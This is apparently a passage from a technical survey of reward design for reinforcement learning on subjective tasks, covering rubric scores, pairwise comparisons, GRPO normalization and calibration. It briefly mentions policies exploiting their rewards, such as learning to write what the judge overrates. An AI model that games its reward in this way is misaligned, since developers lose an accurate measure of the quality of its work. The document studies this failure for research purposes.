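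This even mixture is what game theorists call a minimax winner, a policy whose responses no other policy beats more than half the time on average. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a policy can find one by training against itself. The reward for a response y is its expected win rate against the current policy:

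r(y) = average of P(y beats y′) over responses y′ from the current policy

An all-pairs win rate estimates this from a handful of rollouts. The theorem concerns algorithms whose regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of steps T. If the regret after T steps is Reg(T), the average of all the policies from training is within

2 × Reg(T) / T

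of a minimax winner. The proof doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model or any underlying score. It does need verdicts that don't depend on the order of the responses, and a set of policies that includes all mixtures of its members. The basic version also assumes exact average preferences, though Swamy and colleagues extend it to individual comparisons.

They also constructed a case in which standard training on a fixed reward model misses the minimax winner. When one policy clearly beats all others, self-play finds it. Under certain conditions on the margins, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, faster than the usual 1/√T.

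The guarantee covers the average of the policies, not the last one, which developers would normally release. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on circular preferences about where to finish, and its finishing point moved round in full circles over the course of training. The average was close to what the theory predicts, but at any point in training the robot favoured one direction. A language model could drift between styles in the same way, though they didn't test language models. When they flipped some preferences at random, self-play did noticeably worse than a learned reward model on some tasks, because the reward model averaged out the errors.

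*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) addresses the problem of the last policy. It adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model and proves that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. Its algorithm trains the policy against a mixture of the current policy and the starting model, and the final policy converges to that equilibrium. The proof applies to tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every response, but not to neural networks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the analysis also assumes the preference model is known.

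Neither proof covers GRPO, which divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. At the even mixture of plotted, comic and lyrical stories, every style has the same expected reward, so any differences within a group come from the judge's noise and which responses happen to be in the group. The division scales these differences up to advantages of the usual size, which can keep pushing the policy away from the equilibrium it has just reached.

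## Can rubrics and comparisons be used together?

Rubrics and comparisons can be used together because a rubric determines what the judge considers, while a comparison is one way for the judge to give its answer. Developers choose each separately, which gives four combinations. The numbers of judge calls are for eight rollouts and four criteria, with one answer per call and every pair compared once.

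| | One overall answer | An answer for each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | One rating, such as 7 out of 10 (8 calls) | A mark on each criterion (32 calls) |
| Compare two responses | One verdict on which is better (28 calls) | A verdict on each criterion (112 calls) |

The two columns overlap because a judge can read a whole rubric and still give one answer. The best reward in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment was one such overall rating. QUEST's final scale falls between the two rows because its judge reads two reports together but scores each one.

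### Criteria written for each pair

A rubric written in advance may not mention the main difference between two particular responses. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the judge write new criteria for every comparison. The judge is a general-purpose language model with no extra training.

1. The judge receives a general guide that describes good responses and explains how to write and weight criteria.
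2. It reads a rollout and a reference response and lists their main differences.
3. It turns these differences into criteria, each with a weight w.
4. On each criterion, it gives a verdict v from −2, if the rollout is much worse, to 2, if it is much better.
5. A formula outside the judge takes the weighted average of the K verdicts:

   s = (w₁v₁ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

6. Separate checks cover requirements that can be verified on one response, such as a word limit. Each check adds a fixed amount γ to the reward if the rollout passes and subtracts γ if it fails.

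With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and verdicts of +1, −1 and +2, the weighted average is (3 − 2 + 2)/6 = 0.5. During training, the reference is a random rollout from the same group, as in the same team's Writing-Zero. One drawback is that rollouts in a group can be scored on different criteria. One story might get 0.5 on criteria about plot and another 0.4 on criteria about tone, and GRPO would give the first a higher advantage.

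The table shows the judge's accuracy on response pairs with known preferences. The pairs come from RewardBench v2, which covers many skills, and from Chinese user votes in the PPE Preference dataset.

| Method | RewardBench v2 | Chinese user votes |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each response | 86.1% | 76.2% |
| Comparing, with criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Comparing, without first listing the differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
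| Full method | 90.7% | 82.3% |

Comparing responses was more accurate than scoring them only when the judge wrote its criteria after seeing the responses, because it could then choose criteria that fitted the pair.

Jia and colleagues then trained a 235-billion-parameter policy three times, each time with a different reward but the same starting model and training data. The scalar reward model in the table is the classic kind.

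| Test | Scalar reward model | Rubric scores | Rubric comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

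Most of the improvement comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing, not how well it writes. If that test is excluded, rubric comparisons beat the scalar reward model by only about one point. The evidence for better writing is a few sample responses, which the team considers more expressive.

The judge assessed each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. Ties rose from about 30% of pairs at the start of training to 45% by step 70. The same judge produced ties on only 6% to 21% of existing response pairs, probably because those responses differ more than rollouts from one policy do. Judging took 45% of each training step's time, even with 128 GPUs for the judge.

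### Comparing every pair on every criterion

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the same three to five criteria to all rollouts for a prompt. The judge compares every pair of rollouts on each criterion, so each rollout has one win rate per criterion. Eight rollouts and four criteria give a table of 32 win rates, which the method reduces to eight rewards in two stages.

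It first weights the criteria. Each one has a stated importance from 1 to 3, assigned when a language model wrote the rubric. The method combines this with a second weight, computed from the win rates and proportional to

σₖ × the sum of (1 − ρₖₗ) over the other criteria l

Here σₖ is the spread of the win rates on criterion k, and ρₖₗ is the correlation between the win rates on criteria k and l. A criterion therefore gets more weight if its win rates differ widely between rollouts, and less if they correlate with the win rates on other criteria. However, the method rescales each criterion's win rates to run from 0 to 1 before measuring their spread, so a criterion on which the rollouts barely differ can look as informative as one on which they differ widely.

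The second stage constructs two imaginary responses, one with the group's best weighted result on every criterion and one with its worst. If D⁺ is a rollout's distance from the best and D⁻ its distance from the worst, its reward is

r = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

Shen and colleagues give the example of a request for a love poem about feelings that, unlike butterflies, won't fly away. Two of the eight poems show how the distance formula differs from a plain weighted average.

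| Criterion and final weight | Poem 1 | Poem 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Is an original poem, not prose or advice (0.29) | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Expresses the requested contrast (0.30) | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Shows poetic craft (0.21) | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Has a sincere romantic tone (0.20) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Weighted average of win rates | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Reward from distances | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Poem 1's largest lead over poem 7, on the requested contrast, is as big as poem 7's largest lead over poem 1, on craft. But contrast has the larger weight, and the distance formula squares the weighted differences, so poem 1's lead on contrast outweighs poem 7's leads on craft and originality combined. Shen and colleagues' formula therefore lets gains on one criterion cancel losses on another, which is their own criticism of weighted averages. Poem 1 has the lowest win rate in the group on the first and third criteria and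 still gets a higher reward than poem 7.

They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts with rewards from all four combinations.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| A score for each criterion | 67.6 | 33.0 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| One overall comparison | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
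| A comparison for each criterion | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

Switching from scores to comparisons raised the average by about seven points, while switching from one overall judgment to separate judgments on each criterion raised it by about one. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, averaging 38.3 with either kind of score, 48.0 with overall comparisons and 49.8 with comparisons on each criterion. The judge saw the rubric even when it gave one overall judgment, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without any criteria.

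Nearly all of the advantage from comparisons comes from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which also compare responses. On WildBench and WritingBench, the models trained with the four rewards scored within about two points of each other. The same model judged responses in training and in all four tests.

The rows of the table differ in both how they collect verdicts and how they combine them. When the researchers fed scores for each criterion into the MatrixReward formula, the average was 57.9. Comparing responses instead of scoring them added 5.2 points with the same formula, but used far more compute. The full method used 2 billion judge tokens, while training on one overall score used about 0.07 billion.

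The benefit of splitting the comparison into criteria also depended on the formula for combining the verdicts. A plain weighted average of the win rates on each criterion gave 59.8 and relying on stated importance alone gave 60.2, both lower than the 61.8 from one overall comparison. The final advantage over the single comparison was 1.2 points, which is small enough to be chance. Asking for the verdicts on all criteria in one call per pair cut judge tokens by 74% and lowered the average only to 62.2.

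### Adding criteria during training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* also compares every pair of rollouts on each criterion, but it starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest. With five criteria in use, the four earlier ones have a weight of 0.125 each. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model.

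The 100-step interval comes from a test in which the researchers trained each policy on a single criterion for 200 steps. Each policy kept improving on its criterion, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point changes the target before further training on the old one lowers story quality too much.

The main policy, Qwen3-4B, kept improving past 1,000 steps. On FictionBench, a story-writing test, its win rate against the starting model reached about 75% by step 1,300, averaged over five runs. A policy trained on scores from a fixed rubric levelled off early, at 55% to 65%. Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs of responses and preferred the main policy to the starting model 70.5% of the time. They didn't compare it with the fixed-rubric policy, but GPT-5.2 did, and chose the main policy 71.4% of the time.

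Further runs separated the effect of comparing responses from that of adding criteria. The first two columns show win rates against the starting model, and the last two show the improvement in health advice. The consensus subset uses only criteria that several medical professionals validated.

| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | HealthBench | HealthBench consensus subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
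| Scores, fixed rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Comparisons, fixed rubric | 69.6% | 68.2% | – | – |
| Scores, growing rubric | 55.7% | 61.4% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Comparisons, growing rubric | 73.9% | 69.3% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Comparing responses produced most of the improvement on fiction, while adding criteria produced most of it on health advice, where comparing contributed little. The paper's explanation is that a judge can fairly reliably score questions such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, but needs a second story to judge how clear a plot is. This fits the earlier evidence that comparisons help most where scores are coarse or inconsistent.

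The four-point gain on FictionBench from adding criteria to comparisons is less certain, because shuffling the order of the criteria gave results from 73.9% to 81.0% on FictionBench and from 51.4% to 72.1% on Creative Writing v3. Adding criteria more clearly helped preserve variety. When comparisons used a fixed rubric, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell to 83% of its initial value within 300 steps, but with a growing rubric it was still at 93% at the end.

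The method gets more expensive as the rubric grows. With eight rollouts, a full set of 13 criteria takes 364 verdicts for each prompt.

### Comparing responses to find missing criteria

Comparisons can also improve a rubric without producing the reward. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) start with a human-written rubric for each prompt. At each training step, a language model compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria, about eight per prompt after removing duplicates. A judge then scores each rollout on its own, using both the old and new criteria.

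One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is mentioning that limewater turns milky, so two responses that both mention this get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. The researchers present the first addition as a merit missing from the rubric. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on this difference would reward a false statement. Comparing two responses can show that they differ, but the model still has to identify which one is right.

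Qwen2.5-7B was trained on several versions of the rubric. In the last row, the earlier version is the policy from just before the current update.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Held-out human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 61.0 |
| Human-written, plus some drawn from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 62.9 |
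| Human-written, plus some drawn from comparisons | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 63.2 |

Criteria drawn from comparisons did better than criteria drawn from single responses on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. But most of the AlpacaEval gain disappeared after adjusting for length, and the two methods performed almost equally well on the held-out human rubrics.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. This supports adding criteria that belong to the true standard of quality, but it doesn't limit the error that a wrong criterion could introduce.

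### Rubrics and comparisons in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI combined the two methods in a production model, Kimi K2. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model ranks its own responses to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs under three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics describe the assistant's general values, prescriptive rubrics target known ways of exploiting the reward, and the third kind, written by staff, covers particular types of instruction.

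The judge first learns from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating it with results from tasks that have checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there will carry over to subjective tasks. The company credits the whole process with improvements in creative writing and other areas, so the contribution of the rubric comparisons alone isn't known.

*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends model judges to coding, search and the creation of documents and other artifacts, where they supplement rewards from verifiable checks. The judges assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't adapt to just one.

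### When a requirement should override a comparison

Suppose a user wants a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit. One rollout is polite, clear, well organised and concise, but never asks for the money. The main criterion has a weight of 3 and the four minor ones have a weight of 1 each. On the Open Rubric System's scale, the letter might get −2 on the main criterion and +2 on each of the others:

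(3 × (−2) + 4 × 2) / 7 = +0.29

The letter beats a reference that does ask for the deposit. Gunjal and colleagues write that factual correctness must outweigh style, but giving it the largest weight doesn't ensure this. If all criteria are scored on the same scale, the main one is certain to outweigh the others only when its weight is greater than all of theirs combined.

Another problem is that comparisons don't show whether either response meets a requirement. In the love-poem example, all eight responses were poems, yet their win rates on being "an original poem, not prose" ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, and this criterion had nearly the largest weight. The judge may have been ranking their originality, but a yes/no check on whether each response was a poem would have given all eight the same result.

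It therefore makes sense to check requirements that have a threshold and compare responses on everything else. The check's effect on the reward depends on the formula. In the Open Rubric System, passing one check instead of failing it changes the reward by 2γ, while the comparison part can differ by up to 4 on the normal scale. A check is certain to override the comparison only if γ is greater than 2.

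The Open Rubric System's judge can also veto a response. If only one of the two responses breaks a rule on safety, accuracy or explicit instructions, the judge scores that criterion ±100 instead of between −2 and 2. This makes the violation decisive, but under GRPO it would also leave the other responses with nearly equal advantages. For example, if one of eight rollouts has a reward of −50 and the others range from −1 to 1 with an average of 0, the seven acceptable ones all get advantages between +0.32 and +0.44. The policy would learn to avoid the violation but almost nothing about which acceptable response was best.

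A moderate bonus avoids this. MatrixReward's quality reward lies between 0 and 1, and a response in the required format gets an extra 1. A response in the wrong format then can't score higher than one in the right format, and the quality reward still ranks the responses within each of these two groups.

Kimi K2 applies rubrics less strictly. Moonshot can mark a rubric as mandatory, but the judge may still weigh it against its own assessment of response quality. That is reasonable for a rule with legitimate exceptions, such as avoiding jargon, but risky for a rule that requires the correct drug dose.

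Developers can test these rules before training. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, had annotators try two scoring rules on attempts at different stages of completion. One based success on the critical items, and the other took a weighted average of the critical and minor items. The annotators voted on which rule worked better for each task.

An override also needs a reliable check, because one mistake can send the best response to the bottom of its group. On the part of RewardBench v2 that tests precise instructions, the Open Rubric System was 73.5% accurate with a 235-billion-parameter judge but only 26.9% accurate with an 8-billion-parameter one. A program can count words or detect a missing section more reliably than either judge. For requirements that only a model can assess, a large weight is safer than an override unless the judge is rarely wrong.

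## When do reward differences mean the same thing across prompts and over training?

Calibration covers whether reward gaps within a group match gaps in quality, whether a value means the same thing on different prompts, and whether it keeps that meaning during training. For example, a love poem and a letter to a landlord may both earn a reward of 0.8 without being equally good. A gap of 0.2 may matter more for one than for the other, and a poem that earns 0.8 later in training may be worse than one that earned it earlier.

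| Reward | Gaps within a group | Same value on different prompts | Same response later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | Depend on the weights, and vanish at full marks | Comparable only if the rubrics are equally demanding | Same reward if rubric and judge stay fixed |
| Comparison with one reference | On average, nearly proportional for rollouts close to the reference | Comparable only if the references are equally hard to beat | Same expected reward if reference and judge stay fixed |
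| Win rate over anchors | On average, nearly proportional near the middle of the anchors | Comparable as a rank if one policy wrote all the anchors | Same expected reward until developers replace the anchors |

The last column is about a single response that doesn't change. Even with a fixed judge, the typical response that earns 0.8 can get worse during training if the policy learns to write what the judge overrates.

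Developers can correct uneven gaps between scores if they can observe a later outcome. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a judge scored the intermediate steps of tool-using agents from 0 to 3. The researchers counted how often tasks succeeded after each score and adjusted the scores to match, so a 2 moved up if tasks succeeded about as often after a 2 as after a 3. This method can't be used for a poem, which has no later success to count. Such corrections also keep the scores in the same order, which is why Landesberg found that they barely changed which response was chosen as best.

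### Differences in scale that cancel out

GRPO makes the second question less important than it looks. Multiply every reward in a group by a positive number c and add d. The group mean m becomes cm + d and the standard deviation s becomes c × s, so the new advantage is

(crᵢ + d − (cm + d)) / (c × s) = (rᵢ − m) / s = Aᵢ

*ViRA* (2026) proves that this holds even if c and d differ from group to group. A judge could mark poems out of 10 and letters out of 100, and be much stricter about letters, without changing the update. The same is true if the judge's scale or strictness changes during training, because GRPO recalculates the mean and standard deviation at every step.

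This also removes information about the size of the reward differences, which may be worth keeping. The squared advantages in a group average exactly 1 however small those differences are, unless all the rewards are equal.

Normalization cancels only linear changes to the rewards, meaning adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one. *SetGRPO* (2026) confirmed on saved responses that these changes left the training coefficients unchanged, and noted that other changes may alter them. For example, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Squaring the rewards keeps their order but gives advantages of −0.98, −0.39 and +1.37, so the update discourages the middle response.

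### When the scale matters again

Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, objects that the division gives prompts unequal weight, but leaving it out doesn't make the weights equal. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with pass/fail rewards scales a prompt's average update by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) at a pass rate of p. Without the division, the factor is p(1 − p), so a prompt with a 50% pass rate counts 2.8 times as much as one with a 10% pass rate, compared with 1.7 times under GRPO.

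On subjective tasks, the division also magnifies judge noise when rewards are close together, which is another reason to drop it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved both chat win rates and the variety of responses when a classic reward model gave the rewards. It made little difference on mathematics with pass/fail rewards.

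Without GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation, each prompt's reward scale affects training. Suppose one prompt has a rubric of four equally weighted items and another has twelve, and in each group one rollout misses one item while the others miss none. GRPO produces the same advantages for both groups. Without the division, the advantages are three times as large for the shorter rubric, although the missing item may matter no more. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch doesn't help, because it scales both groups' advantages by the same factor.

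Scale also matters when developers add rewards. Suppose response A gets 0.9 for style and 0.4 for accuracy, and response B gets 0.5 and 0.6. A leads by 1.3 to 1.1, but if the accuracy judge used a scale three times as long, B would lead by 2.3 to 2.1. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that normalising each reward separately before adding them prevents such reversals.

*GDPO* (2026) normalises each check's reward separately for another reason, which is that normalising the total can hide how many checks a rollout passed. Suppose one rollout in a group of two fails both checks and the other passes either one or both. The totals are 0 and 1 if it passes one, and 0 and 2 if it passes both, but GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in either case. Normalising each check separately and then summing gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. A final rescaling across the whole batch preserves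 this difference.

Adding a small reward to a large one is risky because the small one determines the entire update when the large one is the same for the whole group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents trained with a small bonus for predictions. In groups where every attempt failed, dividing by the group's standard deviation turned this bonus into advantages of 5 to 9 in absolute value. Training collapsed even in a run that had gradually reduced the bonus's weight to about 0.07. A slight bonus for brevity could likewise determine the update whenever all eight stories in a group get the same rubric score.

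Finally, the scale matters when developers apply one cut-off to all prompts. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a baseline that gave a bonus to responses that passed an automatic check and scored above the judge's average over the training examples. Every rollout may clear that average on an easy prompt, and none may on a hard one, so the bonus cancels out within the group. This could happen often, because most of the variation in GPT-5's scores in Landesberg's data was between prompts. Dropping prompts whose average reward exceeds 0.9 has a similar flaw, because a lenient rubric may give high scores to responses that still differ in quality.

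### Reading progress from the reward

Changes in the reward's meaning during training matter most to people who watch the reward curve. Fu and colleagues recommend stopping training when the average of their predicted win probabilities levels off. In their PPO runs, the policy's win rate under a separate judge was still high at that point. The raw score kept rising while the win rate fell, so it was a poor guide to when to stop.

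*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which about 80% of the responses that receive a reward of 0.8 should be correct, even as the policy changes. For a story, "correct" would need a substitute, such as "most readers prefer it to a given reference". Checking calibration during training takes new human labels, because labels on the starting policy's stories don't show how accurately the judge scores later ones.

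### A win rate is a rank

A win rate can put prompts on a common scale before GRPO does anything. Suppose a judge is perfectly consistent, so that it always prefers the response with the higher latent quality q, and suppose the anchors are random samples from the starting policy. A response then beats exactly those samples that are worse than it. Ignoring ties, its expected win rate is

F(q) = share of the starting policy's responses with quality below q

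This is the response's quantile, or rank, within the starting policy's output for that prompt. A reward of 0.9 means the response is better than 90% of what the starting policy would write. If the starting policy writes the response, its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because a tenth of the policy's responses lie in each tenth of the ranking. On every prompt, easy or hard, the rewards therefore start with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29.

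*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO's normalization, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, treats all prompts alike at the start of training. Later, the policy improves more on some prompts than on others, so their means and spreads diverge, and dividing by the standard deviation starts to reweight the prompts.

When the reference responses come from the starting policy, a response's win rate is its rank among that policy's responses to the same prompt. These ranks can be compared across prompts, but they don't measure absolute quality. A response with a win rate of 0.9 on a prompt the starting policy handles badly may be worse than one with a win rate of 0.1 on an easy prompt. If some prompts have human-written references and others have references from the policy, even the ranks aren't comparable.

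*InfAlign* proves that this rank doesn't change under any strictly increasing transformation of the underlying score, whereas GRPO cancels only shifts and changes of scale. But equal differences in rank don't mean equal differences in quality. If quality has a bell-shaped distribution, responses one, two and three standard deviations above average have ranks of 0.841, 0.977 and 0.999. The second and third differ in quality as much as the first and second do, but their rewards differ by only 0.02. With eight anchors, the response ranked 0.977 would beat all of them 83% of the time, so it would usually tie with the one ranked 0.999.

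An inconsistent judge weakens the link between win rate and rank. A response two standard deviations above average is better than 98% of the starting policy's output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins only 68% of its comparisons if latent quality on that prompt has a standard deviation of 0.4, but 91% if the standard deviation is 1.6. The same rank therefore earns different rewards on the two prompts, although the reward carries more information about how far ahead the response is.

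Using more anchors also makes a response's estimated rank more accurate. *InfAlign* gives a bound on the largest error in any response's estimated rank. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.14 with the 100 anchors per prompt used in its experiments, and 0.48 with eight. The typical error is less than half the bound.

### Rewards measured from a reference point

Classic reward models have the same problem with scales because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. A score of 2 can be excellent on one prompt and mediocre on another. Several methods fix the zero point by measuring each score relative to the scores of reference responses.

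Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if it would be preferred to a reference. They show that if training should favour good responses, the reward should be the logarithm of the chance of winning:

u = log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))))

Here r is the response's score and r_ref is the reference's. Suppose two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and a standard penalty for moving away from the starting model, training would favour the second over the first by an extra factor of 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01, which is closer to how much the difference would matter to most readers.

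For helpfulness, the reference score was at about the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. At every penalty strength, policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on raw scores and relied less on shortcuts such as formatting every response as a list. Subtracting the reference score without taking the logarithm changed nothing. Taking the logarithm without a reference score made results worse, because a fixed zero point was too high for some prompts and too low for others.

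The logarithm also changes how summed rewards rank responses. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding the logarithms multiplies the chances, giving 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response ranks higher. This treats the two judgments as independent for any given response.

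Fu and colleagues use the chance of winning itself as the reward. In a PPO experiment, their policy reached a length-adjusted win rate of 70.8% against its starting model. A policy trained on the logarithm of that chance reached only 47.6%, slightly worse than the starting model. Rescaling scores by their running minimum and maximum did nearly as well as their method after one pass through the data, at 67.0%, but that policy's win rate fell during a second pass, while the first policy's held up. Their models and data differed from those in the earlier study, so the logarithm may need different settings.

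Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the rank, and for a mathematical reason. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by

exp(R/β) / Z

where R is the reward and Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the starting policy's responses. Rare high rewards dominate that average. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no sampling is needed:

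Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

The policy can then learn from single scored responses, without pairs or groups. A given β also has the same effect on every prompt. When β is 0.1, for example, raising a response's rank from 0.5 to 0.6 always multiplies its relative probability by 2.7.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reached length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 50.6% after training on one dataset and 49.8% on another. SimPO, the best of three methods that learn from pairs, reached 49.2% and 47.0%. With a Mistral model, the two methods performed about equally. On the first dataset, the best Llama policy used one reference per prompt, so each rank was 0 or 1. A stronger model had written that dataset's responses, and most of them outscored nearly anything the starting policy would write, so extra references added little. When the starting policy had written the training responses,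 more references helped. The study didn't include GRPO.

*InfAlign* compared its rank-based reward, trained with PPO, with a version of GRPO using 100 rollouts per prompt. Their win rates were similar, which makes sense if much of the rank-based reward's benefit comes from putting rewards on a common scale across prompts, since GRPO already does that. Computing the ranks took about 29% of training time.

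Under GRPO, the reference point cancels out of the raw scores, but the curves still affect the advantages. The table shows the advantages for four responses whose scores are 1 below the reference, equal to it, 1 above it and 3 above it. The rank calculation assumes that the starting policy's scores have a bell-shaped distribution around the reference with a standard deviation of 1.

| Reward | 1 below | Equal | 1 above | 3 above |
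|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −1.18 | −0.51 | +0.17 | +1.52 |
| Logarithm of the chance of winning | −1.52 | −0.21 | +0.59 | +1.14 |
| Chance of winning | −1.35 | −0.44 | +0.46 | +1.33 |
| Rank | −1.44 | −0.38 | +0.67 | +1.15 |

All three transformations reduce the lead of the top response over the next one. *InfAlign* shows that developers can also increase this lead. For a model that will write four responses and keep the best, the paper replaces the rank u with exp(10u), which makes the step from 0.9 to 1 about 55 times as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.6. Rewards like this improved the win rate of models used this way by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, compared with the best existing method.

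### Divided readers or an unsure judge

A win rate of 60% can describe two different situations. In one, 60% of readers prefer a story to its reference and the rest prefer the reference. In the other, every careful reader would prefer the story, but the judge is unsure and picks the reference 40% of the time. The expected reward is 0.6 in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry model assigns both a quality gap of 0.41.

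When 60% of votes favor one story, the right reward depends on whether the judge is unsure or readers are divided. If the judge is unsure, the majority of 101 independent votes would pick the better story about 98% of the time, and a reward of 1 for that story would be right. If readers are divided, a majority of 101 readers would pick the same story just as reliably, but a reward of 1 would ignore the 40% of readers who prefer the other story, while averaging the votes would keep their preference in the reward.

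A 60–40 split in votes can come from readers with settled but different tastes or from readers who are each unsure, and asking the same readers twice can distinguish the two. Readers with settled tastes would repeat their verdicts, whereas a reader who picks one response 60% of the time would give the same verdict twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Repeated calls to one model measure only that model's inconsistency, and it might give the same verdict every time on a pair that splits readers evenly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* also notes that model judges' probabilities are badly overconfident.

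In a small test by Fu and colleagues, two of the researchers separately judged 200 pairs of responses and agreed on 78%. Their model judge agreed with one on 75.5% and with the other on 75%, so most of its apparent errors may be no worse than the disagreement between two people. The two researchers and the model still gave the policy similar win rates, between 68.5% and 71.5%. Each researcher read each pair only once, so the figures don't separate differences in taste from mistakes.

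### Labels that fix the scale

A Bradley–Terry reward model can represent split votes only by shrinking the gap between two scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead give each response an average quality r and a standard deviation s, which says how much judgments of it vary. The chance that response 1 beats response 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

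where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With both standard deviations at 1, a gap of 0.36 gives a 60% chance. But so does a gap of 0.72 with both at 2. Doubling every r and every s leaves all comparisons unchanged, so preferences alone can't fix the scale.

The paper's solution is to add two yes/no labels, called anchors, to each training response. They say whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one, which sorts responses into bad, normal and good. Unlike reference responses, anchors are not something for the policy to beat. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that has an 84% chance of exceeding the low threshold and a 16% chance of exceeding the high one must have an average quality r of 0 and a spread s of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, r is still 0 but s is 2, meaning the response is equally good on average but judgments of it vary more.

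Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which several people or models had judged each pair. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one of these datasets, the version that used labels from a DeepSeek judge ordered 80.4% of RewardBench pairs correctly. The Bradley–Terry version ordered 71.7% correctly, and a version with variances but no labels ordered 73.2% correctly. On a second benchmark, the version with labels scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry version's 59.3%.

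Some of the gain may come from the extra supervision, because strong outside models produced the labels and the baselines didn't get them. The labels also came from a single score per response, so the evidence about disagreement still comes from the split votes. Since s covers both differences in taste and careless verdicts, it doesn't separate divided readers from unsure ones.

The researchers also used the variance to choose among finished responses, by replacing r with a cautious estimate such as r − 1.28s, which a judgment of the response should exceed 90% of the time. More cautious estimates led to better choices according to a separate reward model. PPO training stayed stable with the labelled versions, but with the version that had variances and no labels, the policy soon began to exploit the reward. They didn't test GRPO or win rates. Penalising variance has a drawback for creative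 writing, since it favours a story that everyone finds decent over one that some readers love and others dislike.

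## How do models learn to exploit each kind of reward?

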